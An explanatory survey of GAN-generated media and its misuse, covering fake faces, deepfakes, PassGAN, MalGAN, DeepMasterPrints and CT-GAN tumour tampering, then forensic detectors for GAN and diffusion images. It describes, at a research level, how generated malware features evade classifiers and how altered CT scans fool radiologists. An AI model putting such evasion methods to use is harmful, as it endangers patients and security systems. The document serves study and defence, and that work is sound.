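Unlike an image that hides a message, which is meant to avoid scrutiny, a fake face has to convince the people who look at it. GANs could produce convincing faces by about 2019. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers also tried GANs on passwords, malware, fingerprints and medical scans, with more mixed results.

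### From small grey faces to StyleGAN

The first GAN, in 2014, made small, blurred faces in shades of grey. DCGAN, from 2015, made colour faces of 64 by 64 pixels using convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns anywhere in an image. In October 2017 researchers at the chip company Nvidia reached 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by training in stages. Their networks started with images of 4 by 4 pixels and gained new layers each time the resolution doubled, so they learned the overall shape of a face before its details.

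Nvidia's StyleGAN, from December 2018, passes the random numbers through a separate small network and uses the result to adjust every layer of the generator, whereas earlier generators took the numbers in only at the first layer. The early layers mainly control pose and face shape, and the later ones control details such as hair colour, so a user can change one and keep the other. On a new collection of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, the Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 8.0 for the staged method to 4.4. StyleGAN2 lowered it to 2.8 a year later and removed some telltale flaws, including blob-like marks and teeth that stayed in place when the head turned. StyleGAN3, from 2021, made skin and hair texture move properly with the face, which matters mostly for video.

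Nvidia's release of the StyleGAN code in February 2019 probably mattered more for misuse than any of these improvements. Training the model took about a week on eight expensive graphics processors, but Nvidia also published the trained weights, so anyone with one suitable processor could make new faces in moments. That month, a website called This Person Does Not Exist began showing visitors a new face each time they reloaded the page.

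### The first deepfakes were not GANs

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. The software used a pair of autoencoders, not a GAN as many accounts say. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. The two autoencoders, one for each person, shared an encoder but had separate decoders. The encoder therefore learned to describe pose, expression and lighting in the same terms for both people, while each decoder learned one person's face. Feeding a description of the first person to the second person's decoder produced the second person's face with the first person's expression.

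This training needs no discriminator, since it only compares each rebuilt face with the original, pixel by pixel. That comparison favours blurry results, because blurring avoids large errors. Programmers soon added a discriminator to make the faces sharper, which brought GAN losses into face swapping.

Face swaps and StyleGAN also lend themselves to different kinds of harm, because StyleGAN invents people while a face swap puts a real person into a scene that never happened. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as in December 2018, and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. All the people in the pornographic videos it analysed were women. The exact percentage is uncertain because Deeptrace could count only videos it found in public, and some websites existed solely to host sexual deepfakes. Still, most of the known victims were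 women in sexual videos, despite early worry about faked politicians.

### Whether people can tell

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, published three experiments with StyleGAN2 faces. They matched 400 generated faces with 400 photographs of people of similar age, race, gender and appearance, and showed each participant 128 of the 800 images.

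In the first experiment in Farid's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, 315 people judged whether each face was real. They were right 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 219 people first saw examples of typical flaws and learned after each answer whether it was correct. They were right 59.0% of the time.

In the third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48, according to Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing*. Smiles can't explain the difference, because fewer of the generated faces were smiling (58.8%, compared with 65.5% of the real ones), according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces lie closer to the average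 face, which people tend to trust. The effect is statistically significant but small, about a third of a point, and the experiment didn't test whether people would act on that trust, for example by sending money.

The 48.2% figure applies only to human viewers, and software can use regularities that people overlook. For example, the eyes are at the same place in the picture in every StyleGAN face.

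Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested whether about five minutes of training helps people spot AI-generated faces. They used 80 StyleGAN3 faces and 80 photographs, and compared ordinary participants with "super-recognisers", people who score exceptionally well on tests of face recognition. In the training, participants looked at examples of flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then practised on ten faces with feedback. Separate groups took the test with and without training. In one version of the test they saw a single face and said whether it was real, and in the other they saw two and picked the fake.

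| Group | Fakes spotted, untrained | Fakes spotted, trained | Pairs right, untrained | Pairs right, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% | 42% | 48% |

Without training, ordinary participants did worse than chance. They identified only 31% of the fakes, and the sensitivity and bias scores that Gray and colleagues report imply that they mistook roughly 46% of the photographs for fakes. The fakes therefore looked more real to them than the photographs did. Training only brought them up to chance. Trained super-recognisers did clearly better, although by the same calculation they still mistook about 36% of the photographs for fakes. Training helped both groups by a similar amount, which suggests that super-recognisers rely on something other than the flaws they were taught to look for.

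Some later results are more encouraging. The Australian National University (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, describes successful training by its Emotions and Faces Lab. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that attention to the right visual cues "nearly doubled" people's accuracy. Accuracy can only double if it starts at 50% or less, so the gain reflects how badly people did beforehand as well as how much they learned.

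Training also has to keep up with the generators. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that American adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. The images were not limited to faces. Older adults, whom scammers often target, may also be the easiest to fool. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports that they had a stronger tendency to see generated faces as more real than photographs.

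### Fake people with profiles

A generated portrait is harder to trace than a stolen one, because a reverse image search finds no original. In June 2019 the Associated Press reported on a fake LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones", who claimed to work at a Washington think tank and had connected with officials and policy experts. Specialists who examined her picture concluded that a GAN had probably made it. That December, Facebook removed a network of more than 600 accounts, some with generated profile pictures, that promoted pro-Trump material.

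In 2022 Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 LinkedIn profiles whose faces appeared to be generated. Many seemed meant to find customers for companies, sending the first sales message and handing over to a human salesperson when someone replied.

Kai-Cheng Yang, Danishjeet Singh and Filippo Menczer measured how common GAN faces were on Twitter in a study published in 2024. They searched a sample of active accounts for the eye position typical of GAN faces, then checked the candidates by hand. They estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts used a GAN face, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. These accounts spread scams and spam and amplified coordinated messages. The true share could be higher, because cropping or rotating a picture moves the eyes and the search could miss it.

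At that rate, asking people to look more carefully would achieve little. Suppose four profiles in 10,000 have a generated face. A trained super-recogniser who checked all 10,000 would find two or three of the fakes but also reject about 3,600 real people.

### PassGAN and the cost of a guess

Websites usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that nobody can directly reverse. Someone who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. The usual tools, such as HashCat, generate guesses by applying expert-written rules to common passwords, such as adding digits or replacing letters with similar-looking numbers.

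In *PassGAN*, Hitaj and Ateniese (2017) trained a GAN on passwords leaked from the gaming company RockYou, without giving it any rules. In the main test, PassGAN matched 34.2% of almost two million passwords from the same leak that were not in the training set. It also matched 21.9% of a set from LinkedIn. The main methods compared with it were HashCat and FLA, a 2016 neural network that generates passwords one character at a time. The table shows how many different guesses each method made on the RockYou test.

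| Method | Different guesses | Passwords matched |
|---|---|---|
| HashCat, Best64 rules | 0.36 billion | 31.8% |
| FLA | 0.75 billion | 33.0% |
| PassGAN | 0.36 billion | 15.1% |
| PassGAN | 6.0 billion | 33.1% |
| PassGAN | 7.1 billion | 34.2% |

With the same number of guesses as HashCat, PassGAN matched less than half as many passwords. It needed eight times as many guesses as FLA to match more passwords. Hitaj and Ateniese argue that comparisons should focus on the total number of matches, because storage is cheap and an attacker can generate the guesses in advance. But the attacker still has to hash and test every guess, and careful websites choose a slow hash function to make this take longer.

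"PassGAN: A Deep Learning Approach for Password Guessing" reports that adding PassGAN's guesses to HashCat's raised the number of matches by 51% on RockYou and 73% on LinkedIn. PassGAN therefore found passwords that HashCat's rules missed, although it made about 20 times as many guesses.

Part of the problem is that a GAN only produces samples, which can repeat. FLA calculates a probability for each password, so it can list them from most to least likely without repeats. PassGAN had to generate 50 billion passwords to get 7.1 billion different ones. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) adds that the last step of PassGAN's generator, which turns numbers into characters, makes training unstable and can lower its accuracy.

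The result did not hold up well. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six password generators and tested them under the same conditions, with 500 million guesses each. PassGAN matched 12.4% of the RockYou test passwords and 4.0% of the LinkedIn ones, while FLA matched 60.5% and 36.4%. Corrias and colleagues divided the data differently, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the gap between PassGAN and FLA is too large to dismiss. PassGAN also gained the least from extra guesses, although steady growth had been one of its main claimed advantages.

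An improved GAN reached 19.7% on RockYou, far behind the language model PassGPT at 48.9%. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) reports a similar ranking in other tests, with PassGPT at 41.9% and the best GANs at 23.3%. FLA, the best generator in the 2025 comparison, came out a year before PassGAN. Its designers wanted to warn people about weak passwords as they typed them, so it is also dual-use.

### MalGAN and malware that exists only as a list

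Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, attacked malware classifiers. The classifiers' only input was a set of 160 yes-or-no features for each program, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. Hu and Tan's method, MalGAN, changes some features from no to yes but never from yes to no, since removing a function could break the program.

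The attacker can see the labels the classifier assigns but not how it works, so MalGAN trains a second network to predict those labels and uses that network to train the generator. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns the true labels instead.

In tests of the attack, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected 95.4% of the original malware but only 0.2% of the altered versions. When the attacker and the defender trained on different programs, the best of the six classifiers still detected only 2.1% of the altered versions.

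Grosse and colleagues developed the leading alternative, which changes one feature at a time by following the gradient of a neural network. In their tests, with full access to the classifier, 40% to 84% of the altered malware escaped detection. Hu and Tan adapted this method to attack a random forest whose internals they could not see, using a neural network that imitated the forest, but the forest still detected 91% of the altered malware. The imitation had been trained on ordinary programs and became unreliable as the changes accumulated, whereas MalGAN keeps retraining its imitation on its own latest output.

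In each of ten rounds, retraining the random forest on altered malware raised detection to 100%, and retraining MalGAN brought it back to zero. In a similar contest over J-UNIWARD images, the steganalysis detector kept part of its gains. One reason may be that MalGAN could change its features freely, while a stego image has to stay close to its cover.

That freedom is also the main weakness of the evidence. Hu and Tan altered only lists of features. They did not build a working program from any of the new lists, so they never ran one or tested one against commercial antivirus software, which also checks much more than 160 function calls. They also don't report how many harmless programs the retrained classifier wrongly flagged.

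Because the attacker can only add features, a defender can use a classifier whose malware score may rise but never fall when a program calls more functions. Adding calls then cannot help the attacker. Incer and colleagues proposed malware detectors of this kind in 2018, though such detectors cannot treat any function call as a sign of innocence. MalGAN therefore shows that one common design is fragile, but it provides much less evidence about whether the attack would work outside the laboratory.

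### DeepMasterPrints and twelve chances to match

Phones often have fingerprint sensors too small to read a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints during setup and accepts a finger that matches any of them. Roy and colleagues had already shown that some partial prints, which they called MasterPrints, match many different people by chance. The artificial MasterPrints they made were only lists of points where ridges end or divide.

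In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete fingerprint images. They trained a GAN on real fingerprints and then searched its inputs for an image that a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, would accept for as many people as possible. An evolutionary algorithm ran the search, and the GAN, which was not trained to attack the matcher, limited it to images that look like fingerprints. Even before the search, the GAN's prints caused false matches twice as often as real ones, probably because it produced common ridge patterns too often, a fault that helped the attack.

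The test set had 12 partial prints from each of 360 people. The table gives the share of these people that each attack matched at three matcher settings. Each setting is the chance that the matcher will wrongly match two prints from different fingers.

| Attack | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print, at most | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Earlier method, one print | 1.9% | 6.6% | 33.4% |
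| Earlier method, five prints in turn | 6.9% | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| DeepMasterPrint, one print | 1.1% | 22.5% | 76.7% |

The first row is the matcher's error rate multiplied by 12, since an attacker has 12 chances to match each person. At the middle setting, which Bontrager and colleagues consider realistic, one DeepMasterPrint matched more than three times as many people as one print from the earlier method. At the strictest setting, it matched four of 360 people and did no better than the earlier method.

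The advantage shrank on matchers that the search had not used. At the middle setting, the best print made from phone-type scans matched 2.8% of people on Bozorth3 and 3.6% on Innovatrics. Bontrager and colleagues describe the Bozorth3 result as about 30 times better than an average fingerprint, but this appears to compare a print given 12 chances to match with one given a single chance. If both get 12 chances, the advantage is only guaranteed to be a little over twofold. A print made from inked impressions matched 23.1% of people on Bozorth3 but 0.8% on Innovatrics.

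All of these tests used digital images. An attacker would also have to make a physical copy that the sensor accepts as a finger, within the few attempts a phone allows. The study still gives good reason to distrust small sensors, because the weakness comes from accepting a match to any of several partial prints and would remain if a better search method replaced the GAN.

### CT-GAN and the radiologists

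The fourth attack targeted human experts. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN to add lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans or remove it. An attacker might do this to commit insurance fraud, sabotage research or harm a particular patient.

Three radiologists examined altered and unaltered scans without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94% of those with a tumour removed. The altered scans also fooled an AI system for detecting lung cancer. Even after learning about the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021). The warning helped much more with added tumours, perhaps because a removed one leaves nothing suspicious to examine. With only three radiologists,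 the exact percentages are uncertain, but the errors are too frequent to be due to chance.

Older ways to alter a scan include copying one part of an image over another and splicing in part of a different image. CT-GAN automates the work and blends the new tissue into its surroundings in milliseconds. The trial shows that a GAN can fool radiologists. They did not judge scans altered by the older methods, so the trial does not show how much better a GAN is than a skilled forger with editing software.

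CT-GAN came closer to a real attack than the other three. In a penetration test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans on the internal network and altered them. The attack succeeded because the hospital's systems accepted altered files as readily as originals. If the scanner signs each file with a cryptographic key and the radiologist's computer checks the signature, the check will reveal any later change, however convincing a fake tumour looks.

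## Detecting GAN images by the traces they leave, 2018 to 2021

Software could often distinguish StyleGAN2 faces from photographs, even though untrained viewers could not. GANs leave faint regularities in their images, and between 2018 and 2021 several detectors used these to reach more than 99% accuracy in laboratory tests. The detectors were much less accurate on compressed images and on images from generators not used in their training.

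### A stable pattern in the noise

Forensic analysts can sometimes match a photograph to the camera that took it, because small manufacturing flaws in the camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every picture. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2018) tested whether GANs leave a similar pattern in the images they generate.

They ran each generated image through a filter that removes noise, then subtracted the result from the original, which left mostly noise. They described this residue, for image i, as

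R_i = F + W_i,

where F is the fingerprint, which is the same in every image from that generator, and W_i is random. Averaging the residues of N images keeps F but shrinks the random part by a factor of about √N, or about 23 for 512 images. With only a few images, the average was mostly noise. With 512, it settled into a nearly periodic pattern, and the pattern was different for each of the two GANs tested. One was a CycleGAN that turned oranges into apples, and the other was ProGAN, Nvidia's staged generator from 2017, which made pictures of kitchens.

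To find the source of a new image, Marra and colleagues compared its residue with every stored fingerprint and chose the closest. In a test with 22 possible sources (two cameras and 20 GANs or GAN settings), they chose correctly 90.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for guessing. Light JPEG compression barely changed the result. The method had the most trouble with two settings of StarGAN, a face editor that uses a single generator for all its settings.

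Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a neural network to identify an image's source. Given faces from four GANs and real photographs, it was right 99.4% of the time, against 86.6% for the averaging method. They then trained ProGAN ten times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With these ten models and real photographs as the possible sources, the network was still right 99.1% of the time. Changing a single training photograph also produced a distinct fingerprint.

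Every new training run leaves a new fingerprint, so a fingerprint can identify one particular trained generator. This could help a company show that an image came from its own service, but it helps less against a generator that nobody has sampled. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) notes this difficulty in its account of the early fingerprint work.

However, Marra and colleagues found weak correlations between the fingerprints of GANs with the same architecture. *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution* (2021) examined the intermediate versions between StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. Several had a mixture of the two models' fingerprints, and only StyleGAN2's remained after the developers changed the basic layout of the generator and discriminator. A general detector would need to find traces that many architectures share.

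Fingerprints are also easy to damage. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to the images or compressed them as JPEGs, their network's accuracy on the ten ProGANs fell to about 9%, the same as guessing. Retraining it on damaged images raised accuracy to 93% for noise and 88% for compression, but only to 73% for a random mixture of several kinds of damage.

### How enlarging an image copies its frequencies

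The most common explanation for the shared traces is upsampling. A generator typically starts with a small grid of numbers and doubles its width and height several times. Each doubling leaves gaps between the existing values. One common method, transposed convolution, fills the gaps with zeros and then smooths the result with a learned filter.

The effect of the zeros appears in the image's spectrum, which measures how much of the image consists of slow changes in brightness and how much of rapid ones. Take a row of two pixels with values (3, 1). Its spectrum is their sum and their difference, (4, 2). Inserting zeros gives (3, 0, 1, 0), whose spectrum has four entries:

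- The sum of the pixels is 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4.
- The strength of a wave that completes one cycle across the row is 3 − 1 = 2.
- The strength of a pattern that alternates at every pixel is 3 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 4.
- The last entry mirrors the second and is also 2.

The new spectrum, (4, 2, 4, 2), repeats the old one. The alternating pattern, which is the fastest change a row of pixels can hold, is now as strong as the overall brightness. In photographs the fastest changes are very weak, because average power falls roughly with the square of the frequency.

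Other ways to fill the gaps avoid the copy. Repeating each pixel gives (3, 3, 1, 1), where the alternating pattern has a strength of 3 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 0. Averaging neighbours, with the row treated as a loop, gives (3, 2, 1, 2), where the strength is also 0. But both methods leave out the most rapid changes, and a real photograph has a few of them.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, derived both effects for signals of any length and confirmed them with a simple network. Inserting zeros left too much fine detail in the images, and averaging left too little. The next learned filter could in principle correct either error. In their experiments, even three successive 3 by 3 pixel filters could not, but three 5 by 5 pixel filters could greatly reduce the error if training also penalised incorrect spectra.

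### Detectors that use the spectrum

Durall and colleagues turned this into a detector. They computed each image's spectrum and added up the power at each frequency over all directions, reducing the image to a single curve. A simple classifier trained on these curves was 100% accurate on two collections of GAN faces. A method that sorted the curves into two groups without labels was 82% and 96% accurate. On face-swap videos, where the faces were only about 80 pixels wide, the classifier was right for 85% of single frames and 90% of whole videos.

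In the high-resolution face collection, the real and generated pictures came from different websites and datasets, so differences in file processing may have made the task easier. All three tests also used fakes from the same sources as the training images.

*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) used the whole frequency spectrum instead of reducing it to a curve. Averaged over 10,000 images, the spectra of images from several GANs showed a grid of bright points that was absent from the spectra of photographs. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, separated StyleGAN faces from real ones with 75.8% accuracy using pixels and 100% using the spectrum.

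To test the upsampling explanation, Frank and colleagues trained StyleGAN on bedroom pictures three times, each with a different upsampling method. The linear classifier was right 98.2% of the time when StyleGAN repeated pixels, 86.0% when it used its usual smoothing and 84.2% when it used heavier smoothing. Better upsampling therefore weakened the traces, as the explanation predicts, but a small neural network still separated all three versions from photographs perfectly.

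Ordinary image processing was a bigger problem. Frank and colleagues also trained a network on spectra to identify whether a bedroom picture was a real photograph or came from one of four GANs. Its accuracy was 99.6% on clean pictures but 49.0% when about half the pictures had added noise, so it must have misclassified nearly all the noisy ones. With JPEG compression instead of noise, accuracy was 71.9%. Training on damaged pictures raised accuracy to 89.6% with noise and 94.8% with compression.

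### Whether generators have to leave these traces

Durall and colleagues wrote that the errors in the spectrum did not depend on the generator's architecture. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) showed that a small design change could avoid one of these errors. They changed only the last step that doubles the resolution in three GANs that used transposed convolution.

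Whenever the generator's last upsampling step inserted zeros, the images had too much power at the highest frequencies. When it repeated or averaged neighbouring values instead, the spectra were close to those of real images in 22 of 24 experiments, and the images looked about as good as before. Chandrasegaran and colleagues conclude that the excess is not inherent in this kind of generator. The earlier upsampling steps have little effect on it because they produce smaller grids, which cannot hold the highest frequencies of the final image.

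They then tested a detector from *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019), which used three numbers to describe how an image's power falls at high frequencies. The paper had reported up to 99.2% accuracy. After training on faces from the original GANs, the detector caught between 68% and 99.9% of the fakes when the last step inserted zeros, but fewer than 0.5% when the last step repeated or averaged values. In a further test with StarGAN, averaging defeated the detector completely, but it still caught about half the fakes made by repeating values.

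This is strong evidence against relying on a single feature of the spectrum. But Chandrasegaran and colleagues did not retrain the detector on images from the modified GANs, so those images may still have been detectable. The experiments with StyleGAN suggest that retraining a detector on the full spectrum would have worked, since StyleGAN already averages neighbouring values and its images were still easy to detect.

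Upsampling may explain only some of the traces. A 2019 study of 11 image generators found few strong regular peaks in the spectra of ProGAN and BigGAN, yet a neural network could still recognise ProGAN's images almost perfectly. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022), however, averaged 1,000 residues per generator and found such peaks for all the GANs it examined.

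### Training on one GAN and testing on others

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, and tested it on ten other generators. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) Earlier detectors had often failed on GANs that were absent from their training data.

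During training they randomly blurred some images and compressed others as JPEGs, but they did neither to the test images. The table gives results for six of the generators. GauGAN turns a map of labelled regions into a photograph, SAN sharpens low-resolution pictures, and the face swaps come from the autoencoder method behind the first deepfakes. The first two columns of figures give average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, with 100 for a perfect ranking and about 50 for a random one. The other columns describe the detector trained with blurring and compression, each applied to 10% of images.

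| Generator | Ranking, without blur or JPEG | Ranking, with both | Accuracy | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.6 | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 84.5 | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 93.5 | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 89.5 | 78.9% | 85.5% |
| SAN | 93.6 | 70.5 | 50.5% | 68.0% |
| Face swaps | 98.2 | 89.0 | 53.5% | 80.7% |

Blurring and compressing the training images greatly improved detection of BigGAN and GauGAN images, probably because this destroys the finest details and forces the classifier to learn sturdier traces that more generators share. It made detection worse for SAN images, which differ from real photographs only in fine detail. Averaged over all the generators, including ProGAN, the ranking score rose only from 90.1 to 92.6. The benefit was clearer on damaged test images, where the detector trained on clean images did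 worse for every generator.

The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. Training on images of two kinds of object gave an average score of 81.3, and training on 16 kinds gave 91.4. Training on all 20 kinds but with only a tenth of the images gave 87.8.

The accuracy figures are much less impressive than the rankings. For face swaps, the detector gave most fakes higher scores than most real faces but classified only 53.5% of images correctly, because the threshold it had learned from ProGAN did not suit the new images. Choosing the best threshold raised accuracy to 80.7%, but that requires a labelled set of similar images. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold from one real and one fake example, accuracy was 65.7%. Someone with a single suspicious picture of unknown origin may have no examples from which to set the threshold.

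Wang and colleagues also collected 1,000 real and 1,000 StyleGAN faces from a website that stored them as JPEGs. The detector was right 83.6% of the time, and 74.9% of the time after they shrank the pictures. StyleGAN2 came out after they first wrote the paper, and the detector ranked its images almost perfectly, with a score of 99.1 out of 100.

The "for now" in the title refers partly to GAN theory, which implies that no detector could recognize images from an ideally trained GAN. Wang and colleagues point out that no existing GAN had come that far. They expected their detector to work on new generators only if these used similar building blocks, and detectors of this kind later did badly on images from diffusion models. An attacker could also make many fakes and post only one that passes the detector. The detector did no better than guessing on faces altered in Photoshop, the tool used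 for most of the effective visual fakes up to then.

In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors on unfamiliar generators and photographs and on processed images. They concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real use. Hulzebosch and Ibrahimi were affiliated with both the Dutch police and the University of Amsterdam.

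### Face videos and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

A face swap is harder to examine than a fully generated image because only part of each frame is synthetic, the software blends the edges of that part into the real footage, and video compression removes fine detail.

In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) built the first large collection of such videos for training detectors. They altered 1,000 YouTube videos in three ways, producing more than 1.5 million altered frames. The DeepFakes method swaps faces with autoencoders, FaceSwap does so with conventional computer graphics, and Face2Face transfers one person's expressions to another. The table shows how often detectors and people judged single frames correctly.

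| Judge | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.4% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 83.5% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Steganalysis statistics | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.4% |
| People | 72% | 71% | 61% |

XceptionNet, an image classifier already trained to recognise everyday objects, did much better when a face tracker first cropped each frame to the face. The steganalysis method, which used hand-designed statistics of the kind that detect hidden messages, worked well on uncompressed frames. It did worse than human volunteers on heavily compressed frames, where little of the original noise remained. The 143 volunteers, mostly computer science students, had two to six seconds to look at each frame.

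Rössler and colleagues also set up a public benchmark with hidden answers. They altered new videos with the same three methods, resized and compressed them in undisclosed ways, and picked one difficult frame from each. XceptionNet again did best, with an accuracy of only 78.3%.

Facebook then organised a much larger contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with 2,114 teams. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company filmed 3,426 paid actors and used 960 of them to make more than 100,000 fake clips. Most were autoencoder swaps, because these were the most common deepfakes online. The swaps also gave better results than the GAN methods over a wider range of videos, and StyleGAN gave the worst results.

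During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked entries on 4,000 clips that the teams could not download. The final ranking used 10,000 other clips, half from the actors and half from the internet. Facebook announced top scores of about 83% on the public test and 65% on the final one.

The breakdown by Dolhansky and colleagues suggests that the internet videos caused most of this fall. They scored entries by log loss, which is lower when a detector gives a higher probability to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The top five entries scored 0.17 to 0.22 on new clips of actors who were not in the training data, but 0.66 to 0.70 on internet videos. About 40% of all entries scored worse than 0.69 on the hidden test as a whole.

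Detectors with a log loss near 0.69 can still have learned something useful, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Given one real and one fake video from the internet, the best entry would have rated the fake as more suspicious 73% of the time. When the winning entry's threshold was set high enough to catch only a tenth of the fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. This fell to 54% when the threshold was lowered to catch nine tenths.

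Assuming half of the internet videos were fake, the stricter threshold wrongly flagged about one real video in 500. Dolhansky and colleagues say that fewer than one video in a million may actually be a deepfake. At that rate, only about one alarm in 20,000 would be correct. They suggest that a detector is better suited to giving an expert further evidence about a video that already looks suspicious.

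Later contests have kept some of these precautions. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the organisers ran the top entries on a second, private test set. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the leading teams had not tuned their entries to the public test.

### Using GANs to build detectors

Every GAN comes with a discriminator, and in 2021 Aduwala and colleagues tested whether discriminators could be reused to detect deepfake videos. They combined several to make the result more reliable, but the discriminators did badly on videos from unfamiliar sources. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022) reports the conclusion that a GAN discriminator is not a viable detector for deepfake videos.

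One reason is that each discriminator has trained on only one generator's fakes. Yu and colleagues add that each discriminator represents images with its own internal features, so several discriminators can't be compared on a common scale. Their network instead learned one set of features for all the generators.

GANs have been more useful as a source of training data for detectors. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) proposed AutoGAN, which passes a real photograph through a GAN-like generator trained to reproduce it exactly. The copy looks almost the same as the original but contains the traces that upsampling leaves. A classifier trained on such pairs has to learn these traces, because the content of both images is the same. The method needs only a general idea of the architecture of the GANs it is meant to detect, and no images from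 them.

Wang and colleagues tested two AutoGAN detectors, one trained on pixels and the other on spectra. Both were almost perfect on StarGAN and on CycleGAN, whose generator AutoGAN imitates. On GauGAN they scored only 49 and 61, respectively, where a random ranking would score 50. Their averages over the 11 generators were 75.5 and 76.5, far below the 92.6 of the detector trained on ProGAN images.

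Wang and colleagues tried a similar idea with ProGAN's architecture, fitting a separate copy of its generator to each of 44,000 photographs and training a detector on the reconstructions. The detector scored 100 on StarGAN images but only 62 on ProGAN's own. Traces of the architecture therefore seem to be only part of what a detector learns from real GAN output.

A third approach is to train a detector against a forger that targets its weaknesses. In 2022 Liang Chen and colleagues trained a network to choose which region of one face to paste into another and how to blend it. The network learned to pick the settings that made forgeries hardest for the current detector to catch, while the detector learned to spot the forgeries and identify the settings used. They reported better detection of face forgeries from collections that the detector had not trained on. This approach avoids the main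 weakness of an ordinary discriminator, since the forger is trained to produce varied and difficult examples. But the detector still trains only on forgeries made by blending two faces, which may not prepare it for entirely generated faces.

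## Detecting synthetic media after diffusion models replaced GANs, 2022 to 2026

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that a diffusion model made better pictures of everyday objects than BigGAN, one of the best GANs of the time. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone with a good graphics card could run, and diffusion soon became the usual way to make images from text. Detectors trained on GAN images now had to classify images made in a different way.

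### Why GAN detectors missed diffusion images

A diffusion model learns by taking noise out of photographs. During training, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The number a_t ranges from almost 1, which leaves the photograph nearly clean, to almost 0, which leaves almost only noise. The network receives x_t and estimates the noise, and training lowers the squared error of that estimate. Training uses no opposing network, so it avoids the swings and mode collapse of a GAN. Making a new image from pure noise typically takes dozens of steps.

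Diffusion models also leave traces in their images, but these are often fainter than those left by GANs, or different. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), Jonas Ricker and colleagues found that the spectra of the diffusion images they studied lacked the strong grid of bright points typical of GANs and had too little power at the highest frequencies.

Riccardo Corvi and colleagues, in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, found peaks in the spectra of images from some diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, and weaker peaks for others, such as DALL·E 2. Upsampling probably causes the peaks for Stable Diffusion, which removes noise on a small internal grid and then uses a decoder to enlarge the result eightfold in each direction.

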